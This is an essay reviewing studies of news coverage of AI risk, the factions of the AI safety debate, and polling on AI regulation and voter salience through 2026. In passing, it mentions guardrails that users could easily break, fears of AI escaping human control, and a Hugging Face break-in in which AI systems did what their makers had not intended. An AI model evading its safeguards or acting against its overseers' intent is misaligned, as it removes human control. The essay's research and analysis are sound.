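In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford published *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study of AI coverage in six British news outlets. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues found that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. They later looked at which AI experts American and British journalists had cited over 30 years. According to the summary in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), the ten most cited scholars took up 70 percent of the space, only 6 percent of the experts were women, and journalists favoured experts from industry over those at universities. Most studies from those years also found the coverage positive overall.

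Those findings are out of date, because the amount and tone of coverage changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842.

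They then used a program to label the "semantic frames" in 49,120 sentences about AI. A semantic frame, which is much narrower than a frame in Entman's sense, is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, with roles for the people and things involved. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and a topic. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the program marks the artists as the speaker and the use of the images as the topic. The researchers picked out the frames related to danger, crime, weapons or deception and compared how often they occurred before and after the launch. Two researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and judged what the danger was.

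| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger (each reader's figure) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (each reader's figure) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

The rise in the share of articles with a danger frame may be partly a measurement artefact. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, so the program had more chances to find a danger word. Measuring danger frames as a share of all frames avoids this problem, and that share still rose by about a quarter. The frame for warnings became roughly three times as common.

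Most of these warnings concerned dangers other than extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to coverage of particular abuses, such as more convincing email fraud, and partly to more writers mentioning "AI risks" without explaining them. The period they studied also includes the pause letter of March 2023 and ends the day after the extinction statement. Reports on the pause letter presumably account for some of the extra warnings, but the researchers did not count those reports separately.

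A Swedish team (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues) studied far fewer texts for *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). They searched a press archive for opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023, found 318 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics read the 74 articles and judged that the main argument concerned a short-term risk (such as racial bias in facial recognition) in 31, a long-term or existential risk in 11, and no risk in 32.

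Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians 14. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles that did. With so few articles, one frequent writer can make a view seem more widely held than it is. The study is better evidence of what Swedish academics and politicians wanted to argue than of what reporters chose to cover. The three readers divided the articles between them, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

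### Which risks the news emphasises

The two largest studies of AI risks in the news are both from 2025 and by the same three researchers. Both use free English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. In both, OpenAI's model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the negative ones and sorted them into categories. Because the studies share a source, a period and a method, their agreement on a point is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent teams would be. Like Ryazanov and colleagues, they leave out most paywalled newspapers.

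*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as loss of privacy. Existential risk came up in 7.24 percent and environmental risk in 1.86 percent. The researchers had started with 42,853 articles about AI, so existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 percent of that larger set. They concluded that existential risk was a small but not insignificant part of the news, and that reporters were more concerned with tangible, present risks.

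The 7 percent is a rough figure. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the harms themselves, and GPT-4o matched them rather poorly, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the cases the two had found. Even in some of those categories, more than a third of the model's labels differed from theirs. Still, if news coverage focused mainly on extinction, errors of this size would be unlikely to hide it.

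The other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, used 12,385 articles from six countries. Its list of risks was different, and GPT-4o agreed with human coders much better on it (0.90). Priorities varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, which form a single category in this study, appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles but only 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people was the most common category in Britain and Australia, while American outlets covered misuse less than those in any of the other five countries.

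The researchers also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The table gives the share of articles in each group that mentioned a risk.

| Risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
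| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

By these numbers, right-leaning outlets worry more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two groups mean different things by it. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error. Both kinds of story go into the same category. In Britain in 2018, the Reuters Institute found that mainly left-leaning outlets covered discrimination, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics.

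Coverage in the category for failures of AI safety also differed, with left-leaning outlets writing about weak guardrails that users could easily break and right-leaning ones writing more often about machines that might wipe out humanity. The 27-country study also found existential risk slightly more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). All these articles came out before President Trump called such fears a hoax, which may have changed the pattern.

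### Why risk words don't measure conflict

None of these figures shows how often reporters used the conflict frame. A program that counts risk words would give a high score to a story that began "Criminals could use AI to attack hospitals, researchers warned on Monday", even though that sentence describes no dispute. It would miss a story that began "OpenAI has split with Anthropic over open models", which reports a dispute without using any risk words.

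To measure conflict, someone has to read the whole story and judge how the people in it treat one another, as Semetko and Valkenburg's coders did for Dutch political news. Allaham and colleagues measured only how often each risk appears and left the question of how reporters frame it to later research.

None of these studies coded coverage of open letters separately, and their literature reviews mention no study that did. The closest is probably Roe and Perkins's analysis of 671 British headlines about AI from the first months of 2023, when the pause letter came out. They looked for general themes and found no strong polarisation.

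A study of how the news covers open letters would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect every story published in the week after a letter and have two people separately record whom the reporter named first, whether the story stated the request and its conditions correctly, and whether it quoted a reply. Until somebody does this, critics have to rely on headlines they picked themselves. These can show that some editors turned the July 2026 request for tools into a call for a slowdown, but not what share of editors did.

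### Industry claims and doom in the same story

Good evidence from before 2022 supports the complaint that reporters repeat industry claims. Besides the British figures, Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Canadian study arguing that mainstream media avoided controversies about AI because the country was promoting its AI industry as a national project. The evidence from after ChatGPT's release is less direct. Ryazanov and colleagues found that words for making statements and for holding a leading position became more common in sentences about AI, which they take as a sign that journalists were quoting experts, executives and politicians more. They didn't count how many of those people worked in industry.

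The comparison of articles before and after ChatGPT supports the complaint about doom if the critic means that warnings have become more common and vaguer. If the critic means that human extinction dominates AI news, the 7 percent in the 27-country study and the 11 articles out of 74 in Sweden are strong evidence against it. But averages can hide short bursts of coverage. A subject that takes up 7 percent of the articles over nearly three years could still lead the news for two days after a famous person signs a letter, and people may remember mainly that coverage.

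Both complaints can be true of a single article, even though they sound like opposites. In 2018 an industry-led story was typically about a new product, but by May 2023 it could be about three chief executives who had signed a statement about extinction. A reporter who led with them was passing on a message that was both frightening and from the industry. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that such stories help AI companies attract staff and investors. It argues that news outlets also benefit, because they gain readers and because people tend to find pessimists clever and optimists naive, which makes the outlets more credible. These incentives are plausible, but the paper takes most of them from critics' writings and does not measure how much anyone gains.

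### Counting the factions

Journalists and scholars who map the whole debate nearly always find more than two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several in the tech industry alone within days of the pause letter. In June, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) found "at least three extremes": people trying to prevent doomsday; Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, who criticized both. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also counted three. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *AI Triad Dialogue Across Differences*, calls them accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. These are much the same as the three camps in *The Stories We Govern By* and similar to Fortune's, so different observers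 at least keep arriving at a three-way division.

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide NPR published during the argument over Coxon's resignation, describes the dispute as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but a debate among many voices and ideologies. The picture above it shows six people who are hard to sort into two sides: Timnit Gebru, Dario Amodei, David Sacks, Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Hinton and Li are both eminent scientists, but he supported SB 1047 and she opposed it. Bannon and Sacks have both worked for Trump, but Bannon signed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, while Sacks has accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Hinton, who has little else in common with Bannon, signed the same call.

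A reporter also can't define one side as the people who are for safety. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that everybody claims to support "AI safety" but people mean different things by it, as with "election integrity" in American politics.

Bristow and colleagues also object to a two-sided picture, but one that sets "Ethics" against "Alignment" rather than safety advocates against industry. In this stereotype, the Ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, while the Alignment camp cares about an AI system escaping human control. Many people saw the quarrel over the pause letter this way. Because this division puts critics of the AI companies on both sides, anyone who says that the debate has two sides has to say which two.

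According to Bristow and colleagues, Alignment researchers think uncontrollable AI is likely enough to plan for, while Ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The Alignment side also tends to add up everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while the Ethics side gives priority to the people who are worst off now. But both camps think companies rarely take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same laws. Bristow and colleagues also list questions that divide people within each camp, such as whether open models will pose a significant risk. Some groups belong to neither camp, such as security professionals, start-up investors and people in poorer countries. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who keep hearing there are two camps will join one.

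### Slow down or speed up

The best research support for two sides comes from Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts on Twitter from 2018 to 2024, and discussed them in 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They concluded that arguments about AI come down to three debates, each with two ends:

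- Method: whether engineers should build AI from rules that experts write, or let it learn from huge amounts of data.
- Mind: whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a co-worker.
- Morality: whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

In the debate about morality, the interviewees mostly emphasised either the benefits or the risks of AI, rarely both. If that is typical, reporters are describing a real division when they write about people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up.

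But the people at the slow end had little in common. One interviewee, Deepak, compared AI companies to the British manufacturers who ruined India's textile industry, and others worried about racial bias or the environment. These concerns differ from the fear that a superintelligence will kill everyone. A person's position in one of the three debates also doesn't necessarily determine their position in the others. Another interviewee, Raymond, hoped that AI would rescue humanity from its decline, but also wanted it to be independent enough to refuse an evil order. If people could freely combine the two positions in each debate, there would be eight types of opinion.

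The study is a limited guide to public opinion. Anthis and colleagues interviewed English-speaking professionals they found through LinkedIn events, and one researcher coded all the interviews. They looked for the main lines of argument and did not count how many people stand at each end.

They also suggest that complicated positions often reach the public as simple ones because people drop details when they pass on an idea. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI, although Yudkowsky had spent years warning people about such a project.

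### Three people who don't fit

A two-sided account describes a whole debate well if someone's answer to one question lets you predict their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues call this "ideological sorting", a term from political science. The number of factions doesn't settle whether a two-sided account is good. People oppose a tax for many different reasons, for example, but it is still sensible to write about its supporters and opponents.

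The prediction can fail badly, as three participants in the debate since 2023 show. Amodei runs a frontier lab and warns about what it builds. Gebru, a former Google researcher, opposed both the pause letter and the companies it was aimed at. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta releases open-weight models, fears that a few institutions will control the most powerful AI.

| Question | Amodei | Gebru | Zuckerberg |
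|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence a realistic prospect? | Yes | No, it is hype | Yes |
| Do people exaggerate the danger of a catastrophe? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Should the law place new duties on AI developers? | Yes, including safety tests | Yes, including disclosure and liability | His company objected to SB 1047 |

On each question, a different one of them disagrees with the other two. Even the two who agree are not natural allies. Gebru and Zuckerberg both dislike talk of doom, but she thinks it lets companies escape blame for the harm they do now, and Meta is one of those companies. Both also object to concentrated power, though Gebru would presumably include Zuckerberg among the few who hold it.

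These are hard cases, and most people may be easier to place. A survey could test this by asking lab employees, ethics researchers, investors and campaigners the same dozen questions and checking how closely the answers align. Bristow and colleagues have supplied many of the questions but did not put them to anyone.

### When a bill needs a yes or a no

The best defence of a two-sided account is that politics often leaves only two choices. Newsom could sign SB 1047 or veto it, and once the bill was on his desk, people's reasons mattered less than which outcome they wanted. Even Anthropic, which had spent the summer halfway between the two sides, eventually told him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A reader following the fight in September 2024 needed to know who supported the bill, who opposed it and how strong each side was. Describing six factions would have made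 that harder to see. The same was true of the 2026 midterm elections, in which two large networks spent most of the AI committees' money.

This is a strong argument for describing a vote in terms of two sides, but the next bill may divide people differently. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for new AI journalists, Justen points out that Bannon and Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. (Justen discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center, gets money from a funder with a large part in the story.) Anthropic hesitated over SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 outright a year later. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in July 2026 it backed both the letter defending open models and the one about pacing the frontier.

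A reporter can therefore accurately write about "supporters and opponents of SB 1047". The phrase "safety advocates against the industry" is more likely to mislead, because it implies that people stay on the same sides from one dispute to the next, and so far they haven't.

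## What letters, rebuttals and coverage do to public opinion

People who say that a letter or a news story has shifted public opinion on AI may mean that readers have come to believe AI is dangerous, that they have started to support a policy such as compulsory safety tests, or that AI has become more important to them relative to other issues, which is a change in salience. Each of these changes can happen without the others. A voter can think that AI will probably end humanity and want the government to regulate it, but still vote on the price of groceries. Polls suggest there are many such voters.

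### After reading one article

In May 2024, American researchers ran an experiment on media framing with about 3,000 people. One group read a cheerful 426-word mock news article about better diagnoses, more efficient work and lessons tailored to each pupil. A second group read a gloomy article of about the same length on the same topics, in which students might, for example, stop learning to write. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

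The gloomy article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, twice as much as the cheerful article raised them. It made people rate federal regulation only 0.21 points more important, perhaps because many already thought regulation was important. The cheerful article had no significant effect on that rating, so a company that answers a warning with good news may make people more hopeful about AI without making them think regulation is less important.

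The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the groups were not quite comparable. Length probably matters too. In an earlier experiment, people saw a picture and a single sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of people who saw no message. Most people who hear about an open letter see something closer to that sentence than to a full article.

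In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles warning of catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading them, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence was overwhelming for the first change and strong for the second. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed participants' views about humans losing control of AI.

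Some of the change in views on testing may come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones before and after the reading. If the change is real, it could be awkward for safety advocates, because bills like SB 1047 rely heavily on tests. A warning that makes people doubt whether tests work might also make them doubt such a bill.

For the main part of the study, the researchers gave another 718 people neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, either keeping or removing human-like phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little difference, even to whom people blamed when an AI system did harm. In 2023, Gebru and her colleagues had feared that talk of "powerful digital minds" would let companies escape blame. Reading such language once does not seem to have that effect, though years of it still might.

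The participants in this study read far more carefully than most people read the news. Hou and colleagues paid them $16.50 to work through several pages and excluded those who failed a comprehension test.

### When someone answers back

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in all. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or largely disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

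In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates of AI risk, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments and polled 500 people. This time 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percent.

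These results are only weak evidence that rebuttals work, because the first poll had just 40 participants and much of the data looks like noise. As a control, AI Impacts included an "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument four out of five, then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

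The argument from expert opinion, which open letters rely on heavily, was the least effective at raising estimates. A reader of the post suggested that the experts' number reassured many respondents. The argument mentioned that experts might put the chance of extinction at, say, 5 percent, but respondents had started at an average of 24 percent and a median of 11. If this explanation is right, the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement were wise to leave numbers out.

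Counterarguments had no such effect on an audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk Nate Soares gave there in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin raised objections for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

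The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which exaggerates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, so a few changed answers can move the median by a whole range.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. An event like this may therefore persuade people mostly because the arguments are new to them. If so, later talks and letters would have less effect on the same audience.

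Soares was there to answer each objection, while AI Impacts' respondents read counterarguments that nobody answered. Perhaps the side that speaks last has the advantage. But the Harvard survey had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and the audience had chosen to attend. 93 percent already agreed with the extinction statement before the talk.

### Scientists, executives and presidents

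These studies didn't compare messengers, so they can't show whether a warning works better coming from Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman or Prince Harry. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving people the same 100-word warning under each name and under no name, and telling half of them that Yann LeCun disagrees. Until they do, claims that celebrities helped the superintelligence statement or that executives hurt the extinction statement are guesses.

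On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears about AI a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters over the next two days and found that 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, close to the 76 percent among all voters. Forty-two percent of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of how he was handling AI policy. The results suggest that his remark hadn't turned his party against AI safety within two days, though many respondents may not have heard it, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison.

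Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They conclude in their subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". A warning might therefore be less effective if one party adopts it, which would be a reason to seek signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

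### Opinion before and after the letters

Much of the support for regulation predates the letters. Rethink Priorities (2023) cites a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, in which 82 percent of Americans supported government regulation of AI.

Support for an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, is harder to trace. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55 percent in favour and 41 percent against. In April, a month after the pause letter, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70 percent in favour and 21 percent against. The letter may have contributed to the difference, but so may the release of GPT-4 or the pollsters' different ways of recruiting respondents. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 68 percent preferred formal review, like that for new drugs,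 while 20 percent preferred a lighter approach. If the questions are roughly comparable, opinion has hardly changed since April 2023, despite three years of letters, resignations and advertising.

Rethink Priorities also asked 2,444 people about the pause itself. Fifty-one percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, while YouGov had found between 58 and 61 percent in favour. Rethink Priorities had told respondents that "some" technology leaders signed the letter and that others disagreed, while one of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000 signing. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap.

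In 2023, 72 percent of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Forty-eight percent expected it to do more good than harm, and 31 percent expected the reverse. Only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

Later polls found more pessimism about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18 percent were more excited than concerned. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported on an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern after a week of warnings.

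Inferring a trend from polls by different firms is risky. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on 16 September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The polling firm Blue Rose Research had found 57 percent earlier in the year. The lower figure is not good evidence that Americans became less concerned in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

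### Believing in extinction and voting on something else

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and didn't rank AI in their top two.

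Jain doesn't calculate how many voters both think extinction is likely and rank AI highly, but these figures give a rough estimate. If 27 percent think extinction is likely and 25 percent think so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent hold both views. That is around 7 percent of the people who expect extinction, close to the 6 percent of all voters who rank AI highly. Rounding makes the figure uncertain, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority. Most of those who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons.

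Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter as much.

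Other polls support this to some extent. Clearer Thinking found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Timing may matter as well, since someone who expects a disaster decades from now can reasonably worry about immediate problems like rent first. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within 50. When YouGov set no time limit, 44 percent called it somewhat or very likely.

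Many respondents may also not quite mean it. Ticking "likely" commits them to nothing, and Rethink Priorities warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject can produce "pseudo-opinions". Either way, "don't care" in the headline goes too far, because a voter can care a good deal about an issue that ranks third.

### How important is AI to voters?

How important voters consider AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Napolitan News Service (2026) had 2,000 registered voters name the most important issue in their own words. Blue Rose Research used maxdiff, which builds a ranking from many comparisons between issues. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) put AI 30th of 40 issues in March but found it rising faster than any other. After the midterm elections, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, according to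 *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, June | Named the top issue in their own words | Not listed, though issues with 1% were |
| Jain, May–June | Picked their two top issues | 6% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | Compared issues with one another | 30th of 40 |
| Buchanan's firm, after the election | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
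| NBC exit poll, November | Said whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The last two results can both be true, because dozens of things can be a major factor in someone's vote but few can be what drove it. Campaigners will naturally quote the 56 percent if they want to show that AI matters, and the 1 percent if they want to show that it doesn't.

Respondents to Buchanan's poll also wanted action on AI, even though it hadn't decided their votes. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

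A journalist can make the same ranking sound very different. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported below its headline that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Blue Rose had placed AI below average, which is consistent with Gizmodo's description because an issue can rank 30th and still be ahead of those three.

### Who gets the credit for September?

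Blue Rose's rankings show that AI was already rising in importance as a political issue in March 2026. Safety advocates hoped that Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace that September would make it a major one. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reported on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon's posts, that data centres, utility bills and fears about jobs were making voters angry. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic candidate Paige Cognetti was already running an advertisement that compared data centres to the companies that had once exploited the state and left a mess behind.

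Any rise in the autumn would therefore have had several possible causes: Coxon, the break-in at Hugging Face, electricity prices, layoffs, and the campaign advertisements. These factors also affected one another. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

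To isolate the effect of one message, a pollster would need to ask people the same question before and after they saw it, and ask similar people who never saw it. Such people would be hard to find for posts as widely read as Coxon's. A daily survey would at least show whether opinion moved on 9 September or had been drifting for months.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the vote, reported that the economy and the cost of living ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns in an AP-NORC survey. In a separate poll, 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

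### ITIF against Blue Rose

Pollsters on both sides of SB 1047 had produced results that suited their side, and the argument over polling continued in 2026. Blue Rose Research's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* argued that voters see AI as one more way for the rich to rig the economy. *Polling as Propaganda*, from the technology think tank ITIF, called the deck a Democratic messaging document. ITIF is linked to the Center for Data Innovation, which had opposed the pause proposed in 2023.

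ITIF is right about the purpose. The last slide of results ranks topics by how much videos about them increase support for Democrats. The slide's sample script includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a number that ITIF says has no credible basis. Testing that script can show that a frightening claim wins votes, but not what voters think without hearing one.

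ITIF also has a point about the question on workers. Respondents chose between helping people who lose their jobs, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose the first and 20 percent the second. Both options have a downside, but the first option's downside affects only the companies. The choice would have been harder if the first option had also mentioned higher taxes or slower growth.

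The charge of priming is weaker. ITIF complains that Blue Rose described the economy as "rigged" before measuring people's views, but that language is in the commentary on the slides. The question printed there also offered the opposite view, that America is mostly fair to people who work hard. Blue Rose asked that question in December 2025 and the question about workers in a separate survey in March 2026, so the first can't have primed answers to the second.

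ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced finding, that 44 percent of respondents were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent were pessimistic. ITIF calls this "actual public sentiment". But it too chose the result that suited it, leaving out a second question from the same slides, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic.

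Another pair of answers suggests that mentioning AI can by itself raise concern. Fifty-two percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, and fifty-six percent were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Taken literally, the second concern can't be more justified than the first, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job.

### What the alternative does to a poll

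The AI Policy Institute, which wants strict regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to make several similar choices. It reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the question, while support for a ban varied much more.

| Proposal | Alternative offered | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
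| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with safeguards and job protections | 38% |

Using the same survey, an advocate of a ban could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters prefer it, and an opponent could report that only 21 percent do. The institute interprets this to mean that people choose a ban mainly to reject having no rules at all, and the results support that interpretation. For the same reason, the strong support for restrictions in the poll that accompanied the superintelligence statement does not necessarily mean that people would choose a prohibition over compulsory tests.

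The institute's most impressive figure, 86 percent support for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems, is also its least informative. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement that left out how the switch would work and what it would cost. When California legislators tried to require one in SB 1047, much of the argument was about those details.

The institute published every question, so readers can check such things. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) goes further by testing 79 economic policies with arguments for and against each, and ranking them against one another. CSAIP works with Blue Rose and has its own preferences, but a ranking is harder to exploit than a single percentage, because nearly any sensible-sounding policy can get a majority when people consider it alone.

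### Talking about harms people can see

Some advocates have concluded that they should talk less about extinction and more about jobs, children and electricity bills, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration took much the same approach.

This is probably good advice for raising salience. Most of The Argument's respondents who ranked AI highly didn't expect extinction. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 data, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely related to daily worry than expecting it to end humanity was. Even among AI Impacts' arguments about catastrophe, those about ordinary human processes getting out of control did better than those about hostile new machines.

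People who become interested in AI because of their electricity bills will want those bills addressed. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, expects that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI", and questions whether public attention to AI will turn into attention to its gravest risks. A legislator could satisfy angry voters by blocking a data centre and paying for job retraining, without placing any new limits on what frontier labs can train. That would be a success for a campaigner whose main concern is unemployment, but it might use up the public's interest without reducing the risk of losing control of AI.

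Critics already accuse safety groups of hiding their real aims, and a group that fears extinction but campaigns only on power bills would prove them right. But Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't make people care less about immediate harms, so a campaigner can probably mention both.

Concrete examples can go beyond jobs and electricity. The Hugging Face break-in was a real event with a victim, and it involved AI systems doing what their makers hadn't intended. Advocates could test whether a plain account of it works better than a story about layoffs or a warning about extinction. They would need to ask people, both the same afternoon and a month later, which issues matter most to them and whether they support compulsory tests for frontier models. Blue Rose's video experiments measured support for Democrats instead.
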